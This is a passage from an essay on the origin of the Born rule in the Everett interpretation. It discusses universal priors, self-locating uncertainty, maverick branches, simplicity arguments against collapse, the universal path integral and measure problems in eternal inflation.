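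B also behaves oddly when branches divide. Suppose the rare outcome occurs and an unrelated event then divides its branch into nine equal ones. Each has a third of the original branch's amplitude, because the squares of the nine amplitudes add up to the original square. Under B, the nine branches together have three times the weight of the undivided branch, which makes the two outcomes of the original measurement equally likely. Under equal counting, the rare outcome's probability rises to nine tenths, while under A it stays at one tenth.

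The same calculation works for any power. If a branch's weight is its amplitude's size a raised to the power p, dividing it into N equal branches changes the total from a^p to

N · (a/√N)^p = N^(1 − p/2) · a^p,

and the two are equal for every N only when p is 2. This is one answer to where the square comes from, but it assumes that weight should be some power of amplitude and that later branching shouldn't change the total. The author of *I'm still mystified by the Born rule* writes in the discussion that he still can't trace the 2 in the rule to its origin, and separates that from the question of why nature should use a rule of this family at all.

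A commenter on Christiano's post objected that an explanation of the Born rule would derive it from something simpler, whereas Christiano hadn't derived it from UDASSA but had adopted it because it fits the data. Christiano replied that Occam's razor explains the rest of physics in the same way. It seems no more mysterious to him that A locates us, when B is also a possible way of locating observers, than that we have these laws of physics and not others. He mentions Dai's suggestion that B might pick out only structures that aren't self-aware, but doesn't rely on it.

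The reply is good enough for predicting the next measurement, but it gives up one of the attractions of the Everett interpretation, that the evolving quantum state would be the whole theory. Here the theory is the quantum state plus a sampling procedure chosen to fit experiments.

### Uncertainty after the split

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) try to derive the Born rule from a principle about reasonable belief. They start with an observer's uncertainty about which branch they are in after the branches split but before they see the result. Every observer goes through this stage, however briefly, because a measuring device at room temperature decoheres in less than 10^-20 seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds.

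Many philosophers think that if several copies of you have identical experiences, you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of them. Applied to branches, this rule is equal counting, and Sebens and Carroll illustrate its flaw with an example. Alice's device measures a particle that has equal amplitudes for "up" and "down". If the result is up, a second device measures Bob's particle. Alice hasn't looked at either result. After the first measurement there are two branches, so equal counting gives "down" a probability of one half. The second measurement splits the "up" branch in two, so the probability of "down" drops to one third, even though nothing has happened to Alice or her device in the meantime.

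They propose instead that the probabilities Alice assigns to her device's readings should depend only on the state of Alice and the device. For equal amplitudes, the Born rule then follows from comparing two ways of wiring a second display. In one, the second display shows a heart when the first shows "up" and a diamond when it shows "down". In the other, the heart and diamond are swapped.

- Alice and the first display are in the same state under either wiring, so the probability of "down" is the same.
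- Alice and the second display are also in the same state under either wiring, so the probability of a heart is the same.
- A heart accompanies "up" under the original wiring and "down" under the new one.

The probability of "up" therefore equals the probability of a heart, which equals the probability of "down". Each must be one half.

For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, they add displays that divide the "up" part into two, which gives three branches of equal amplitude. Similar swaps show that the three are equally probable, and two of them contain "up", so "up" has probability 2/3. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same method would use nine branches for the likelier outcome and one for the other. The Born rule then becomes a kind of branch counting that works only once the branches have equal amplitudes.

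The whole derivation depends on the principle that the rest of the world is irrelevant. The calculation above used the same condition to single out the square, but here an argument supports it. A skeptic can reply that the standard quantum description of Alice and her device already assigns a squared amplitude to each reading, so the derivation may assume more of its conclusion than it appears to.

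Sebens and Carroll also have to limit the principle. If someone builds a duplicate of Alice on Neptune, she can no longer treat Neptune as irrelevant, because she might be the duplicate. Bob's measurement also increases the number of Alices, but Sebens and Carroll don't count it as relevant. Their reason is that the new branches can share the probability of the old one, whereas with a duplicate on Neptune, the unrestricted principle would keep the probabilities of the original copies fixed and leave none for the duplicate. They admit that the change in the quantum state might matter, and they call their derivation provisional.

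Their treatment gives different answers in two quantum versions of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In one, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday if a particle is "up" and only on Monday if it is "down". The three awakenings are equally probable, so "up" has probability two thirds. In the other, a second measurement splits the "up" branch, and Beauty wakes on Monday in one of the resulting branches and on Tuesday in the other, so "up" has probability one half. In UDASSA's terms, extra copies within one branch add weight, but splitting a branch only divides its existing weight among the copies.

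### Branches where the rule fails

Everett called branches whose records violate the Born rule maverick branches. One example is a branch whose record of the 1,000 biased measurements shows the common outcome exactly 500 times. The address of such a record takes about 1,737 bits under the Born code, and all such records together have a weight of about 2^-742. A predictor who accepts the code can ignore them. On the Everett interpretation, however, these branches exist, and the physicists in them have good evidence against quantum mechanics.

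Everett argued that maverick branches can be ignored because their total weight shrinks to zero as the number of measurements grows. Hsu (2015), in *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics*, reports that most supporters of many worlds now consider this circular, because small weight is a reason to ignore a branch only if weight already means probability. He makes a similar objection to arguments about what a rational observer should believe or bet. These arguments assume an observer whose instruments work and whose memories fit the Born rule, without explaining why you and I are on such a branch.

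Hsu doubts that maverick branches are lifeless. Decoherence is so much faster than any biological process that it could be many orders of magnitude slower without harming anyone, although such a slowdown would be extremely improbable by the Born rule. He sees no way to exclude these branches without either a new physical mechanism or an externally imposed measure. Such a measure would give the probability that a self is in a particular branch, which he thinks goes beyond what we usually regard as physics.

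UDASSA openly includes a measure of this kind, so Hsu's objection fairly identifies a drawback of Christiano's answer. Randall (2014), in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, hopes to reduce this drawback by deriving the measure from information theory. He points out that critics who expect every branch to count equally are also making an unproved assumption. He also considers existing proofs of the Born rule adequate, especially Gleason's theorem. The theorem shows that, in all but the simplest quantum systems, the Born rule is the only consistent way to assign probabilities if an outcome's probability doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures with it.

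Randall considers cancellation the more serious difficulty. If two amplitudes for the same outcome can cancel, it is hard to see amplitude as an amount of something countable. He proposes that an outcome's probability depends on its information content, which amplitudes may ultimately measure. He presents the idea as an outline that involves some educated guesswork, with no new formal proof.

In *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, Randall (2016) adds that counting worlds, observers or outcomes conflicts with the Everettian premise that the quantum state is what is real. In *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, Randall (2018) tries to make the approach work for people who find many worlds extravagant or who treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

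The universal prior can't produce cancellation by itself, because it adds up positive weights and a second route to an outcome can only add programs to the sum. Randall's scheme uses complex-valued counts, which can cancel, but this assumes something very close to what he set out to explain.

### Whether the theory leaves room for probability

Two papers from the summer of 2026 reach opposite conclusions about the Everett interpretation. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that supporters of the interpretation cannot account for the Born rule by postulating it, deducing it or inferring it from experience.

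According to one argument, the probabilities of branches can't be postulated, because the basic laws mention only the quantum state and its evolution. Branches emerge from these through decoherence, so a basic law can't assign probabilities to them. Similarly, someone who had derived the existence of tables from chemistry couldn't then add an axiom that the tables are yellow.

Deducing the weights of branches requires a premise about probability, and Adlam and Barandes find no acceptable one. They answer symmetry arguments, such as Sebens and Carroll's, with a dartboard analogy. A round board looks the same from every angle, but we can't infer where a dart will land from that unless we know something about how people throw. On the Everett interpretation, nothing corresponds to the throw. Every outcome occurs and no process selects one of them for you, so there are no symmetries of such a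 process to guide your expectations. They think appeals to rational choice also fail. If a skeptic asks why they should follow the recommended policy, the natural answer is that it will probably succeed, which assumes the notion of probability that the argument was supposed to supply.

Adlam and Barandes's case against inferring the Born rule from experience applies directly to Christiano, who expects the rule to hold because it has held before. On the Everett interpretation, every possible series of later results follows every possible series of earlier ones. After a record with 900 common outcomes, the next measurement gives both results the same amplitudes as it would after a record with 500. In a single world, induction relies on the assumption that nature is uniform, which might be true. Adlam and Barandes argue that the corresponding assumption about observers' records can't be true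 if every pattern fails in some branch and we have no prior notion of probability that lets us discount those branches.

A universal prior partly explains how a record can count as evidence. Each hypothesis combines a quantum state with a sampling procedure, and the record changes the odds between procedures. A procedure that switches tomorrow gets less weight because specifying the switch takes extra bits. This doesn't help the people in branches where the pattern breaks, who used the same prior and are just as real. The low weight of those branches comes entirely from the prior.

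Adlam and Barandes would call that a bare stipulation about what to believe. They expect their argument to apply also to how priors are chosen in general and to any probability about one's own location, including location in a cosmological multiverse. If so, it counts against UDASSA's weights for locations as much as its weights for branches.

Wallace says that some alternatives to the Everett interpretation reproduce the predictions of quantum theory for slow particles without electromagnetic radiation, but that nobody has satisfactorily extended them to quantum field theory, on which most of quantum theory's successes depend. He also observes that philosophers have never agreed about what makes it true that a neutron has an even chance of decaying in the next 608 seconds. In his view, if quantum mechanics is right, that chance is, or at least depends entirely on, squared amplitudes in the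 presence of decoherence. He would sooner revise philosophical ideas about probability than abandon a successful theory that conflicts with them.

This is a strong reason not to discard quantum mechanics on philosophical grounds, but it doesn't show why someone should set their expectations by squared amplitude. Adlam and Barandes also respond to the lack of rivals, saying that if the best available theory doesn't explain the statistics it is supposed to explain, physicists should keep looking for a better one.

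### Does simplicity favor Everett over collapse?

In *Decoherence is Simple*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the Everett interpretation doesn't violate Occam's razor by adding vast numbers of worlds, as critics often claim. Solomonoff's precise form of the razor penalizes the length of a program, not the number of things it produces, so extra branches don't make a theory more complicated any more than extra galaxies do. A collapse program has to compute the evolving quantum state, as an Everettian program does, but it also needs code to recognize measurements, choose an outcome at random and delete the others. If that additional code takes 50 bits, collapse starts with 2^50 times less weight than the Everett interpretation.

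The comparison leaves out that both programs must match the observer's record. A program that prints every branch, like the program that runs every universe, predicts nothing until further bits select the branch that matches. A collapse program matches the record through its random choices.

| What the program must contain | Everett interpretation | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| How the quantum state evolves | Schrödinger's equation | Schrödinger's equation between collapses |
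| How likely each outcome is | Born rule, in the sampling procedure | Born rule, in the law of collapse |
| What the alternatives are | A rule for picking out branches | A rule for when and how collapse happens |
| Which outcomes occurred in the 1,000 measurements | About 469 bits | About 469 bits |

The last row is the same for both views, so the observed outcomes can't support one over the other. The remaining difference is between a rule for picking out branches and a rule for collapse, and Yudkowsky's argument counts only the collapse rule. Procedure A needs a definition of a classical configuration. To predict a long record, it also needs a way to link configurations at successive moments into a single history, which the Born rule doesn't provide. There is no agreed way to write this part of the program, so we don't know how large any advantage for Everett is, or perhaps even which view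 has the advantage.

Solomonoff's method doesn't rule out many worlds. Some critics go further and say it does, because every program consistent with the evidence prints just one history, but such a program could compute all the branches and then read random bits to decide which one to print. An Everettian would call those bits a branch's address, and a believer in collapse would call them chance. The prior gives the program the same weight under both descriptions, and its predictions don't depend on whether the unprinted branches are real. A prior that penalizes computing time could make a difference, since a program that deletes branches may have less to compute.

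The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that many worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics and doesn't violate Occam's razor. But in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, he calls the inference from interference experiments to the existence of the other worlds "brittle". The straightforward reading takes quantum mechanics to describe the entire universe and assumes that no later discovery will change that description.

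Dynamical collapse theories propose such a change, replacing Schrödinger's equation with a partly random law that makes large systems settle into one outcome. Experiments can look for the effects of this law, so a predictor can use evidence as well as program length to compare such a theory with Everett's. According to Wallace, experiments have already ruled out many versions, and they may confirm or refute the whole class within the next few decades.

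## Weighing an unlikely branch against different laws

A physicist who records a result that is very improbable under the accepted laws can explain it in two ways. The laws may be right and the physicist may be on a branch with very little weight, or the laws may be wrong and the true ones may have made the result likely. A universal prior can compare these explanations because it halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to specify the laws and for each of the roughly log2(1/w) bits needed to specify a branch of weight w.

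### One bit for one bit

Suppose Theory 1 takes 500 bits to state and gives the whole record a probability of 2^-100. Theory 2 takes 580 bits and gives the same record a probability of 2^-10. To compare them, the predictor multiplies each theory's prior weight by the probability it gave the record. This is equivalent to adding the theory's length in bits to the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, which is 100 for Theory 1 and 10 for Theory 2.

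| Hypothesis | Bits of law | Bits of chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Theory 2 | 580 | 10 | 590 |
| Theory 2, if its laws were longer | 620 | 10 | 630 |

If Theory 2's laws take 580 bits to describe, they are 80 bits longer than Theory 1's, but Theory 2 needs 90 fewer bits to specify chance outcomes. It is therefore favored by 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If its laws take 620 bits, they are 120 bits longer with the same 90-bit reduction, and Theory 1 is favored by 2^30 to 1, about a billion to one. The physicist should then conclude that the accepted laws hold and that something very unlikely has happened.

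An observation's low probability under a theory is not by itself evidence against the theory. Any particular record of a million fair coin flips has a probability of 2^-1,000,000, but for a typical record, a law that made it certain would have to contain all the results and would be about a million bits longer than the fair-coin law. A record of a million heads is just as improbable under the fair-coin law, but a very short law predicts it. If "always heads" takes 30 more bits than the fair-coin law, the two have equal weight after 30 heads in a row, and "always heads" has 1,024 times the weight after 40.

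On a maverick branch where a fair quantum coin gives 40 heads, this reasoning leads people to the wrong law. But the total weight of such branches is limited. Suppose Theory 1 is true, and consider every branch whose record is at least 2^80 times as probable under the 580-bit Theory 2. Theory 2 gives these records probabilities that add up to at most 1, so the weights of the branches add up to at most 2^-80. As before, this will reassure only those who already take a small branch weight to mean a low probability.

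### A thousand heads after a million fair flips

The forum post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* argues that the universal prior gives the wrong forecast for a quantum coin. An observer has flipped the coin a million times, and the results look fair and incompressible. Under the Born rule, every sequence of the next 1,000 flips is equally likely. But every surviving hypothesis already accounts for the first million flips, so the post treats the complexity of specifying them as "sunk". Specifying 1,000 heads next takes only a few more bits, whereas a typical random-looking sequence takes about 1,000. An observer using the universal prior should therefore expect heads, and the post suggests that the hundred or so simplest surviving programs should outweigh all the others combined.

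A law that matches the fair-coin law for a million flips and then produces only heads might need 10 extra bits for the instruction to switch and 20 to specify when. The prior odds would then be 2^30 to 1 in favor of the fair-coin law. The first million flips don't change these odds, because both laws gave them the same probability. The predictor therefore gives heads on all of the next 1,000 flips a probability of about 2^-30, or one in a billion. The Born rule gives 2^-1000, or about one in 10^301.

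So the post is right that 1,000 heads is far more probable than any other particular continuation, but the other 2^1000 − 1 continuations together have almost all the probability.

The fair-coin law keeps reading random input for as long as the flips continue, so it spreads its weight over all the continuations and needs no extra bits to say when to stop. The claim about the hundred simplest programs would be plausible if every hypothesis instead had one fixed, endless output, because in any list of weights with a finite total, some finite number of items outweighs the rest. *Born rule or universal prior?* made a similar argument, and its author later traced the mistake to picturing the prior as a mixture of deterministic programs that print infinite strings.

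That author had also assumed that a switch adds only a small constant number of bits. A commenter replied that the program must specify how many random flips come first, which usually takes about log2(n) bits for n flips. The codes for the possible switch dates must be distinguishable from one another, so their weights add up to at most 1, even though the switch could come at any flip. If the instruction to switch to heads takes 10 bits, all the laws that switch to heads at some date together have at most 2^-10 of the fair-coin law's weight. The predictor therefore starts with a probability of less than one in a thousand that the coin will ever switch to heads in this way, and that probability shrinks as possible dates pass without a switch.

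### What remains of the objection

*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* accepts that the mixture of hypotheses includes the fair-coin law, so the predictor's probabilities can be lower than the Born rule's by at most a constant factor. But the post says that experiments should reveal this factor, and real quantum coins pass every known test of randomness with no apparent bias toward simple results.

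This confuses the coin with the predictor. The tests apply to the coin, and a predictor that has seen a million fair flips expects the coin to pass them. The constant factor describes how much the predictor loses while learning that the coin is fair. The predictor's total error is bounded, so after a long run of fair flips, little error remains for later flips.

In the discussion of *Born rule or universal prior?*, the author proposed a different test: flipping a quantum coin about as many times as there are bits of information in your brain, then looking for a short program that produces the results. Failure to find one would be evidence against the universal prior. A commenter asked what it would be evidence for. If the failure favored the fair-coin law, you must have started with some mixture of the universal prior and that law, and the mixture is itself a universal prior. The author eventually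 agreed that the original argument didn't work.

Christiano faced the same objection to UDASSA in the discussion of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. A critic asked whether ten heads should occur more often than once in 1,024 attempts, since "ten heads" is simpler than a mixed sequence. Christiano replied that a program that guarantees ten heads must include an exception for those ten coins, in addition to the laws and his location. He accepted that such programs might make ten heads slightly more probable. If the exception takes 30 bits, it adds about 2^-30 to a probability of 2^-10, an increase of about one part in a million.

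Ordinary doubts about whether the coin is fair matter far more. Another commenter pointed out that a slight bias changes the probability of ten heads more than that of a mixed sequence. Suppose a coin favors one side by 51 to 49 and nobody knows which. Ten heads are then 1.8% more likely than with a fair coin, an increase nearly 20,000 times as large as the one from the 30-bit exception.

The problem is more serious if a theory can refer to the present moment. A commenter on *Born rule or universal prior?* pointed out that "heads from now on" needs no bits for the date. If the instruction takes 10 bits, a predictor that started over with this rule at every flip would always assign about a one in a thousand chance to an immediate switch, however many fair flips had come before. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this by fixing the weights of all programs before the record begins, when no program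 can refer to "now".

UDASSA seems more exposed to the problem because it applies the prior separately to each observer-moment. The program's address already specifies a time, which an exception to the laws could reuse instead of encoding it again. How much this matters depends on how many bits the rest of the exception takes. "Heads" is a single symbol in a record that contains only coin flips, but in a universe of particles and fields the program would also have to specify what a coin is and which way up counts as heads. That might take so many bits that the effect is negligible, but nobody has worked it out.

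### Chance, belief, existence or caring

A predictor can trade bits of law for bits of branch address even if the two weights are different kinds of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. That figure looks like a fact about radium that would hold whatever anyone believed. On the same view, a branch weight is a chance that a physical theory supplies, while the weight of a law is only a degree of belief, since as far as anyone knows no physical process chose the laws.

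People often combine degrees of belief with chances. For example, someone who is unsure whether a die is fair or loaded can multiply their degree of belief in each possibility by the chance of rolling a six if that possibility is true. The same multiplication works for Theories 1 and 2, provided the branch weights within each theory add up to 1.

Dai considers four meanings for the weights of possible worlds in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*:

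- **Only one world is real**, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. It then seems arbitrary that this world should be the real one, and lucky that it contains life. We also know nothing about how it came to be real, so we have no basis for choosing the weights.
- **All possible worlds are real**, and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in. Before we observe anything, we have no reason to favor one world over another, yet we can't give all of them equal weight.
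- **Worlds are real to different degrees**, which the weights measure. Some people call this "reality fluid". It seems arbitrary that some worlds should have more of it than others.
- **All possible worlds are real**, and the weights measure how much we care about each one. This is arbitrary too, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

Someone who believes in many worlds might mix these meanings, treating branch weights as degrees of existence and law weights as degrees of belief. Dai applies a single meaning to entire world-histories. If the weights measure existence, each extra bit needed to specify the laws or the branch halves how real a history is. Treating the two kinds of bit equally then seems natural, but it becomes a claim about reality that no observation can check.

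Dai leans toward caring, the option he considers "the most tolerant of arbitrariness". Expected-value calculations multiply each weight by a value, so a factor can be moved from one to the other. A weight of 1/8 on a world where an action is worth 80 units has the same effect as a weight of 1/4 on a world where it is worth 40.

A commenter objected that if the weights are up to us, we might as well care only about worlds where things go well for us. Someone replied that people don't have such preferences. Even if you were convinced that all possible worlds were real, you probably wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets, which suggests that you already care more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this was a good point but still wondered what he would experience, since wishing for things had never worked for him. His preferences can explain his choices without explaining why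 his wishes fail, and this seems to me the main weakness of the caring view as an account of prediction.

A comment on *i like simplicity but not that much* gives a reason why people's care might roughly follow the universal prior: a brain holds a finite amount of information, which limits how it can distribute care over the multiverse. If a computable rule of K bits describes someone's care, then by dominance each world's universal weight is at least about 2^-K times its share of that care. This bound rules out caring a great deal about a world with almost no universal weight, but a person could still ignore a world that has a lot of it.

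In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, David Matolcsi accepts the caring view but sees no reason to care mainly about simple worlds. He estimates that he allocates about 0.1% of his care by mathematical simplicity and the rest by other qualities, such as how dramatic or beautiful a world is.

Matolcsi's observations still lead him to act almost as though he cared mainly about simple worlds. Dramatic worlds would probably not look as lawful as ours does. He therefore gives only 0.1% weight to the idea that acting in a lawful-looking world is the way to influence them, and he divides this by four because the idea is contrived. The other worlds then count for about 0.025% and the simple ones for 0.1%, which gives the other worlds a fifth of the total. He lowers their share to about 1% after considering, among other things, how little he knows about helping them. He says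 the numbers are more or less made up. But as with Theories 1 and 2, a large initial share can't make up for a poor fit with the record.

A more recent post, *PSA*, proposes doing without a measure. It suggests adding up every occurrence of each possible next observation, using a number system where infinity plus one is larger than infinity, and turning the totals into probabilities. A commenter objected that a biased quantum coin leads to two worlds with unequal probabilities, so counting worlds can't be enough. The author replied that the quantum multiverse is a single mathematical structure, and that quantum mechanics could still supply the weights within it.

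The commenter worried about losing a useful feature of the universal prior, namely that it treats universes and the events inside them on one level. The author hopes that simple worlds will turn out to occur more often in the sum, which might restore this feature, but concedes that the value of an infinite sum would depend on the order of its terms. Counting Tegmark's structures had the same problem.

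### The same predictions, different decisions

Two people who use the same weights will make the same forecasts, even if they disagree about what the weights mean, because a forecast depends only on the ratios between weights.

Bets don't reliably show what the weights mean either. Matolcsi tries to define probabilities by betting odds in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, and finds that the odds also depend on what the prizes are worth. Ten dollars paid only if there is hyperinflation is a poor prize, even for someone who expects hyperinflation. In another example, Sleeping Beauty chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number falls below p. She is indifferent at p = 1/3 if eating chocolate twice and forgetting it is twice as good as eating it once, but at about p = 0.38 if it is only as good as eating it once.

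The views can disagree about a choice with larger stakes. *Quantum versus logical bombs* discusses a device with a nine in ten chance of destroying humanity. A logical trigger depends on a mathematical digit that nobody knows yet, so it destroys humanity in every branch or in none. A quantum trigger destroys humanity in branches with nine tenths of the total weight and spares it in the others.

Someone who values survival in proportion to branch weight has no reason to prefer either trigger, but someone who cares more about whether humanity survives anywhere than about how much of it survives will prefer the quantum trigger. For example, if the value of survival is the square root of the surviving weight, the logical trigger has an expected value of 0.1 and the quantum trigger has a value of about 0.32. Some commenters found it alarming that an ethical decision could depend on an interpretation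 of quantum mechanics. Another asked whether this differs from choosing between a 90% risk to all of humanity and the certain loss of nine planets out of ten.

Uncertainty about the laws of physics can work like either the logical trigger or the quantum trigger. Given the record in the table, the 580-bit Theory 2 is favored by 1,024 to 1, so Theory 1 has a probability of 1 in 1,025. Suppose a machine will explode only if Theory 1 is true. If only one set of laws is real, the machine explodes in every branch or in none, as with the logical trigger. If worlds with both sets of laws exist in proportion to their weights, the machine certainly explodes in some of them, as with the quantum trigger. The operator's chance of seeing an explosion is the same in both cases.

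The views can also lead to different decisions after evidence has ruled out a law. Suppose two theories start with equal weight, and an experiment refutes one of them. Someone who can reliably predict your choices asks you for $100. They say that if the experiment had refuted the other theory, they would have given you $10,000, but only if they had predicted that you would pay now.

If you think only one world is real and decide by your current beliefs, you will keep the $100. If you think worlds with the refuted laws also exist, and you still care about their inhabitants according to the original weights, you will compare paying with refusing across all the worlds. Paying gains $10,000 in worlds with half the total weight and loses $100 in the rest, for an average gain of $4,950. You would give the same odds on the next experiment under either view.

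Decision theorists call this type of problem counterfactual mugging. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a version based on whether the millionth digit of π is even or odd. An agent that designs its decision procedure before knowing the answer would probably want that procedure to pay, even after seeing a proof that the other answer was impossible. A universe with different laws is easier to care about than one with a different π, because it need not involve a contradiction. Paying doesn't require believing in other worlds, since someone who thinks only one world is real could choose this policy in advance, while still uncertain which world it is.

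Decisions can go badly wrong when they depend on total branch weight. *Another problem with quantum measure* describes a hypothetical theory in which the measure of our universe grows by 50% a day because other parts of the quantum state keep tunneling into the same state as ours. The theory predicts exactly what we already observe. If it takes 100 more bits to describe than ordinary quantum theory, 171 days of growth offset the difference, since 1.5^171 is about 2^100. Someone who never rescales the weights would then act as though the theory were true and keep sacrificing today's pleasures for later ones that count for more.

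A commenter replied that physicists normally set the total to 1 by convention, so a change in the total isn't a physical change. The post's author answered that the growth is relative to the rest of the universe. A forecaster avoids the problem by dividing by the total weight each time, but a decision-maker needs a separate reason to do the same.

### One quantum sum over all laws

The approaches so far give different laws positive weights and add them. Lloyd and Dreyer (2013), in *The universal path integral*, add amplitudes instead. In an ordinary path integral, physicists find the amplitude for an event by adding up arrows, one for each path that leads to it. A quantity called the action determines each arrow's direction. The arrows can reinforce one another or cancel, and the squared length of the combined arrow gives the probability.

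Lloyd and Dreyer extend the sum to every program that halts:

Σ 2^-ℓ(p) · e^(2πi·U(p)).

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and U(p) is its output, read as a binary number between 0 and 1. The program's length determines the length of its arrow, and its output gives the arrow's direction as a fraction of a full turn. The first part of a program specifies a set of paths and a rule for calculating their actions, so it serves as a law, and the second part picks out one path. The sum therefore includes every computable path integral, along with approximations to those that use continuous quantities.

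In the path integral, different laws can interfere. Suppose two 10-bit programs lead to the same event. Under the universal prior, their combined weight is 2^-9, twice the weight of either one. In the path integral, each program instead contributes an amplitude, which can be pictured as an arrow of length 2^-10. If the two arrows point the same way, they add to a length of 2^-9, and squaring gives 2^-18, four times what either program would give alone. If they point in opposite directions, the event has a probability of zero. Dominance fails because one law can cancel the contribution of another. Lloyd and Dreyer get this cancellation by building quantum amplitudes into the sum from the start.

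Squared amplitudes behave like probabilities only when interference between the alternatives is negligible. Suppose the amplitudes of two mutually exclusive events are drawn as arrows of lengths 0.3 and 0.4. Their squares are 0.09 and 0.16, so the probability that either event occurs should be 0.25. If the arrows are at right angles, the combined arrow has a length of 0.5, and its square is 0.25. If they point the same way, the combined length is 0.7, and its square is 0.49. Lloyd and Dreyer therefore assign probabilities only to histories whose squared amplitudes add correctly, at least approximately, as they do for decoherent branches.

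Squaring also makes the length of the laws matter more relative to the probability of the branch. Each extra bit of law halves the length of an arrow, which divides the probability by four. Suppose Theories 1 and 2 don't interfere and have equally many paths, and each gives the record the same probability as before. The 500-bit Theory 1 then has a weight of 2^-1000 × 2^-100, or 2^-1100, and the 580-bit Theory 2 has a weight of 2^-1160 × 2^-10, or 2^-1170. Theory 1 now leads by 2^70 to 1, although it trailed by 2^10 to 1 under the universal prior. If the theories had unequal numbers of paths, the result could change again, because the bits that pick out a path also shorten its arrow.

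Lloyd and Dreyer point out that observers never see these absolute probabilities. An observer lives in one part of the sum, with its own laws, and sees only probabilities conditional on those laws and the observer's existence. Within that part, the factor for the length of the laws is the same for every outcome, so it cancels. Lloyd and Dreyer expect repeated observation to bring the observer closer to knowing which laws apply. Until then, a predictor has to compare laws, and the comparison depends on whether an extra bit divides the probability by two or by four.

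## Counting observers in an infinite cosmos

Cosmologists also compare worlds with different laws, because in many versions of inflation space contains infinitely many regions with different particles and constants. Predictions then depend on what share of observers live in each kind of region. Most cosmologists try to find these shares by counting observers rather than measuring program lengths, but the counts are infinite.

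### How inflation produces regions with different laws

In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, Alan Guth explains why, once inflation starts, it always continues somewhere. Inflation begins in a false vacuum, an unstable state of space that expands exponentially. The false vacuum decays at random, as a radioactive substance does, but in any successful model it expands faster than it decays. Suppose a stretch of false vacuum triples in length while a third of it decays. The decayed third starts a local big bang and becomes what Guth calls a pocket universe. The other two thirds are each as long as the original stretch, so the amount of false vacuum has doubled. It doubles again with each such round, and pocket universes go on forming forever.

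These universes need not be alike. String theory, an unconfirmed theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, may allow 10^1000 long-lived vacuum states. All of them share the same fundamental equations, but inhabitants of different states would measure different laws. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, describes how quantum tunneling can start a bubble of one state inside another. The bubble has new particle masses and a new cosmological constant, which is the energy of empty space that drives the bubble's expansion. With unlimited time, even very improbable constants occur somewhere.

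This picture is attractive mainly because it may explain why the cosmological constant is so small. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not form if the constant were much larger than 10^-118 in the natural units of quantum gravity. Astronomers later measured a value of about 10^-120. If we live in a typical universe among those with galaxies, we should expect a value not far below Weinberg's limit. Janssen acknowledges that a value a hundred times smaller than the limit looks somewhat unlikely, but thinks a more careful condition on observers might account for it.

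Arguments of this kind weight each type of universe by how often it occurs and how many observers it contains. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) estimates the number of observers by multiplying the number of protons per universe by the number of stars per proton and the number of observers per star. The last factor depends heavily on assumptions about habitability. How often each type of universe occurs is harder to determine, because every type that occurs does so infinitely many times.

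### Choosing a cutoff

As with Tegmark's structures, the fraction of each sort depends on the order of counting. Relativity rules out counting pocket universes in the order they form. None forms in the future of another, so observers who move differently can disagree about which formed first.

Cosmologists therefore choose a cutoff. They count what happens before a certain time, calculate the fraction they are interested in, and then let that time grow without limit. The fraction usually approaches a fixed value, but that value depends on how they define time and what they include.

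*Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* illustrates this with a toy model in which 2^n pocket universes form at step n, and each universe's inhabitants are spread evenly over its lifetime. Suppose each universe lasts ten steps.

| What to count | Share of inhabitants in their universe's first step | Share in its tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who lives before the cutoff | About 1/2 | About 1/1,000 |
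| Everyone in universes that form before the cutoff | 1/10 | 1/10 |

At any given step, half of all the universes formed so far are new. A count that stops at a cutoff therefore includes only the early history of those universes. Moving the cutoff later doesn't help, because new universes always outnumber old ones.

### The youngness paradox

The simplest choice is a proper-time cutoff, which uses imaginary clocks that start together and move with the expanding space. In realistic models the false vacuum grows so fast that the number of pocket universes multiplies by about e^(10^37) every second. Guth argues that a civilization one second more advanced than ours would need a universe at least one second older than the minimum age for ours. Universes that have only just reached the minimum outnumber those older ones by a factor of about e^(10^37), so under this cutoff we could be practically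 certain that no such civilization exists anywhere we can see. Guth considers this absurd result a sign that the cutoff is wrong, not an explanation for the silence of alien civilizations.

The proper-time cutoff also conflicts with the measured temperature of the radiation left over from our big bang, which has cooled to 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The cutoff favors young universes, which are hotter. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, cite Tegmark's estimate that it gives a temperature below 3 degrees a probability of 10^(-10^56). They consider this enough to rule out the cutoff.

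A scale-factor cutoff measures time by how much space has stretched. More units of this time pass per second in a region that inflates quickly, so its speed no longer gives it an advantage. The preference for young universes then acts over billions of years instead of tiny fractions of a second, and is too weak to detect. But the definition fails where space isn't expanding, such as in the clumps of dark matter around galaxies. *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) calls the attempts to repair it somewhat ad hoc.

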